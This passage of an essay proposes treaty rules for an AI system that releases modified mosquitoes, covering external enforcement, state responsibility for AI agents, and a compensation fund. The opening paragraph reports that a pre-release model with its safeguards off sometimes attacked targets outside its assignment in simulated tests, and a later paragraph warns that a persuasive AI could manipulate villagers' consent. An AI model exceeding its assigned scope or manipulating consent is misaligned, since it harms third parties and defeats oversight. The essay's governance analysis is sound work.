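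The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that British government testers also found that a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, with its cyber safeguards switched off, sometimes attacked targets outside its assignment in simulations. These incidents and tests show that giving a capable system a scope does not ensure that it will keep to it. They involved hacking, often under conditions designed to bring out the worst behaviour, so they do not show how often a mosquito system would break its limits.

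Enforcing what one can outside the AI system is more reliable. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) argues that agreements involving AI agents need a way to prevent breaches that does not depend on the agent's willingness to comply, and its method uses a program that checks proofs. For the mosquito mandate, separate software could keep a release container closed unless the strain, place, date and number matched the treaty. The operator could also build a breeding facility too small to exceed the ceiling, which would work even if all the software failed.

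No program can check whether a village really agreed or whether a patient's illness came from the releases. Those clauses depend on inspectors talking to people. A persuasive AI system could also do the most damage with these clauses, so it should not be the one to seek the villages' consent.

### Who answers when someone is harmed

International law does not clearly settle who must answer for what an AI system does. Maas and Olasunkanmi want an AI agent's acts to count as acts of the state that deploys it. Otherwise a state could benefit from a breach without being responsible for it, and the agent might reason that the treaty does not cover it because it is neither a party nor an official of one. They reject giving agents legal personality under international law, because that would separate the agent from the state whose promise it is supposed to secure.

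Maas and Olasunkanmi argue from the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility that a state answers for what its AI agent does. A state answers for bodies that depend on it completely, and an agent cannot run without the computing power that the state supplies. A state also answers for conduct that it adopts as its own and for conduct that it instructs or effectively controls, and it can halt the agent at any moment. The main objection comes from the Commission's commentary, which says that an act of a state must involve "some action or omission by a human being or group". Maas and Olasunkanmi reply that people still deploy and instruct the agent, which is enough to meet this requirement. Their reply is plausible, but they sensibly recommend that states write the rule on responsibility for AI agents into the treaty.

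Attribution is harder when an international organization is in charge. In March 2000, boys in Mitrovica, Kosovo, found unexploded cluster bombs that NATO aircraft had dropped the year before. One went off, killing Gadaf Behrami and blinding his brother. Their father brought a case against France, arguing that French troops, who led the international force in that area, had failed to clear or mark the bombs.

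The European Court of Human Rights rejected the case in 2007 without deciding whether France had been at fault. It found that clearing mines was the job of the UN's civil administration, and that the UN was responsible for that administration's failures. It also attributed the conduct of the NATO-led force to the UN, because the Security Council had kept "ultimate authority and control" over it. The UN is not a party to the European Convention on Human Rights, so the court had no power to judge conduct under the UN mandate and would not hear the Behramis' claim.

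The International Law Commission took a different approach in its 2011 articles on the responsibility of international organizations. When a state lends its officials or troops to an organization, the organization is responsible for their conduct if it has effective control over that conduct. According to the commentary, operational control is more significant than ultimate control. The same year, the European court held Britain responsible for detaining Hilal Al-Jedda in Iraq, because the Council had neither kind of control over his detention.

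Effective control is a better test than ultimate authority, but it is hard to apply to an AI system. A system might release insects beside the wrong village after the WHO had set its limits, a company had hosted it, and Ghana had admitted it, though nobody had chosen that village. Each could then blame another. The treaty should settle this in advance by making the operator and the host state jointly responsible for every choice the system makes, and leaving them to recover any compensation they pay from the company.

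Legal responsibility does little for victims who cannot take their claims to court. In 2010 UN peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti, where it killed nearly 10,000 people. The UN refused the victims' claims, and American courts upheld its immunity. The UN apologized in 2016 and proposed a $400 million programme, but donors gave only a small part of the money. Clause 9 therefore requires a waiver of immunity and payment in advance.

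The rule that residents need not prove fault has a precedent in space law, which makes a state liable for damage its space objects cause on the ground even if it was not careless. After a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor broke up over northern Canada in 1978, Canada claimed about 6 million Canadian dollars, and the Soviet Union paid 3 million without anyone having to prove that its engineers had made a mistake.

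The size of the fund depends mainly on rare disasters. Suppose 5 million people live in the listed districts. If one in 10,000 received 5,000 dollars in a year, the cost would be 2.5 million dollars. If malaria returned after a halt and one in fifty claimed the same amount, the cost would be 500 million dollars. The parties could pay for the first case out of the programme's budget, but for the second they would need insurance or a guarantee from richer governments. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* notes that compensation cannot undo every harm, and 5,000 dollars would not make up for the death of a child in such an outbreak.
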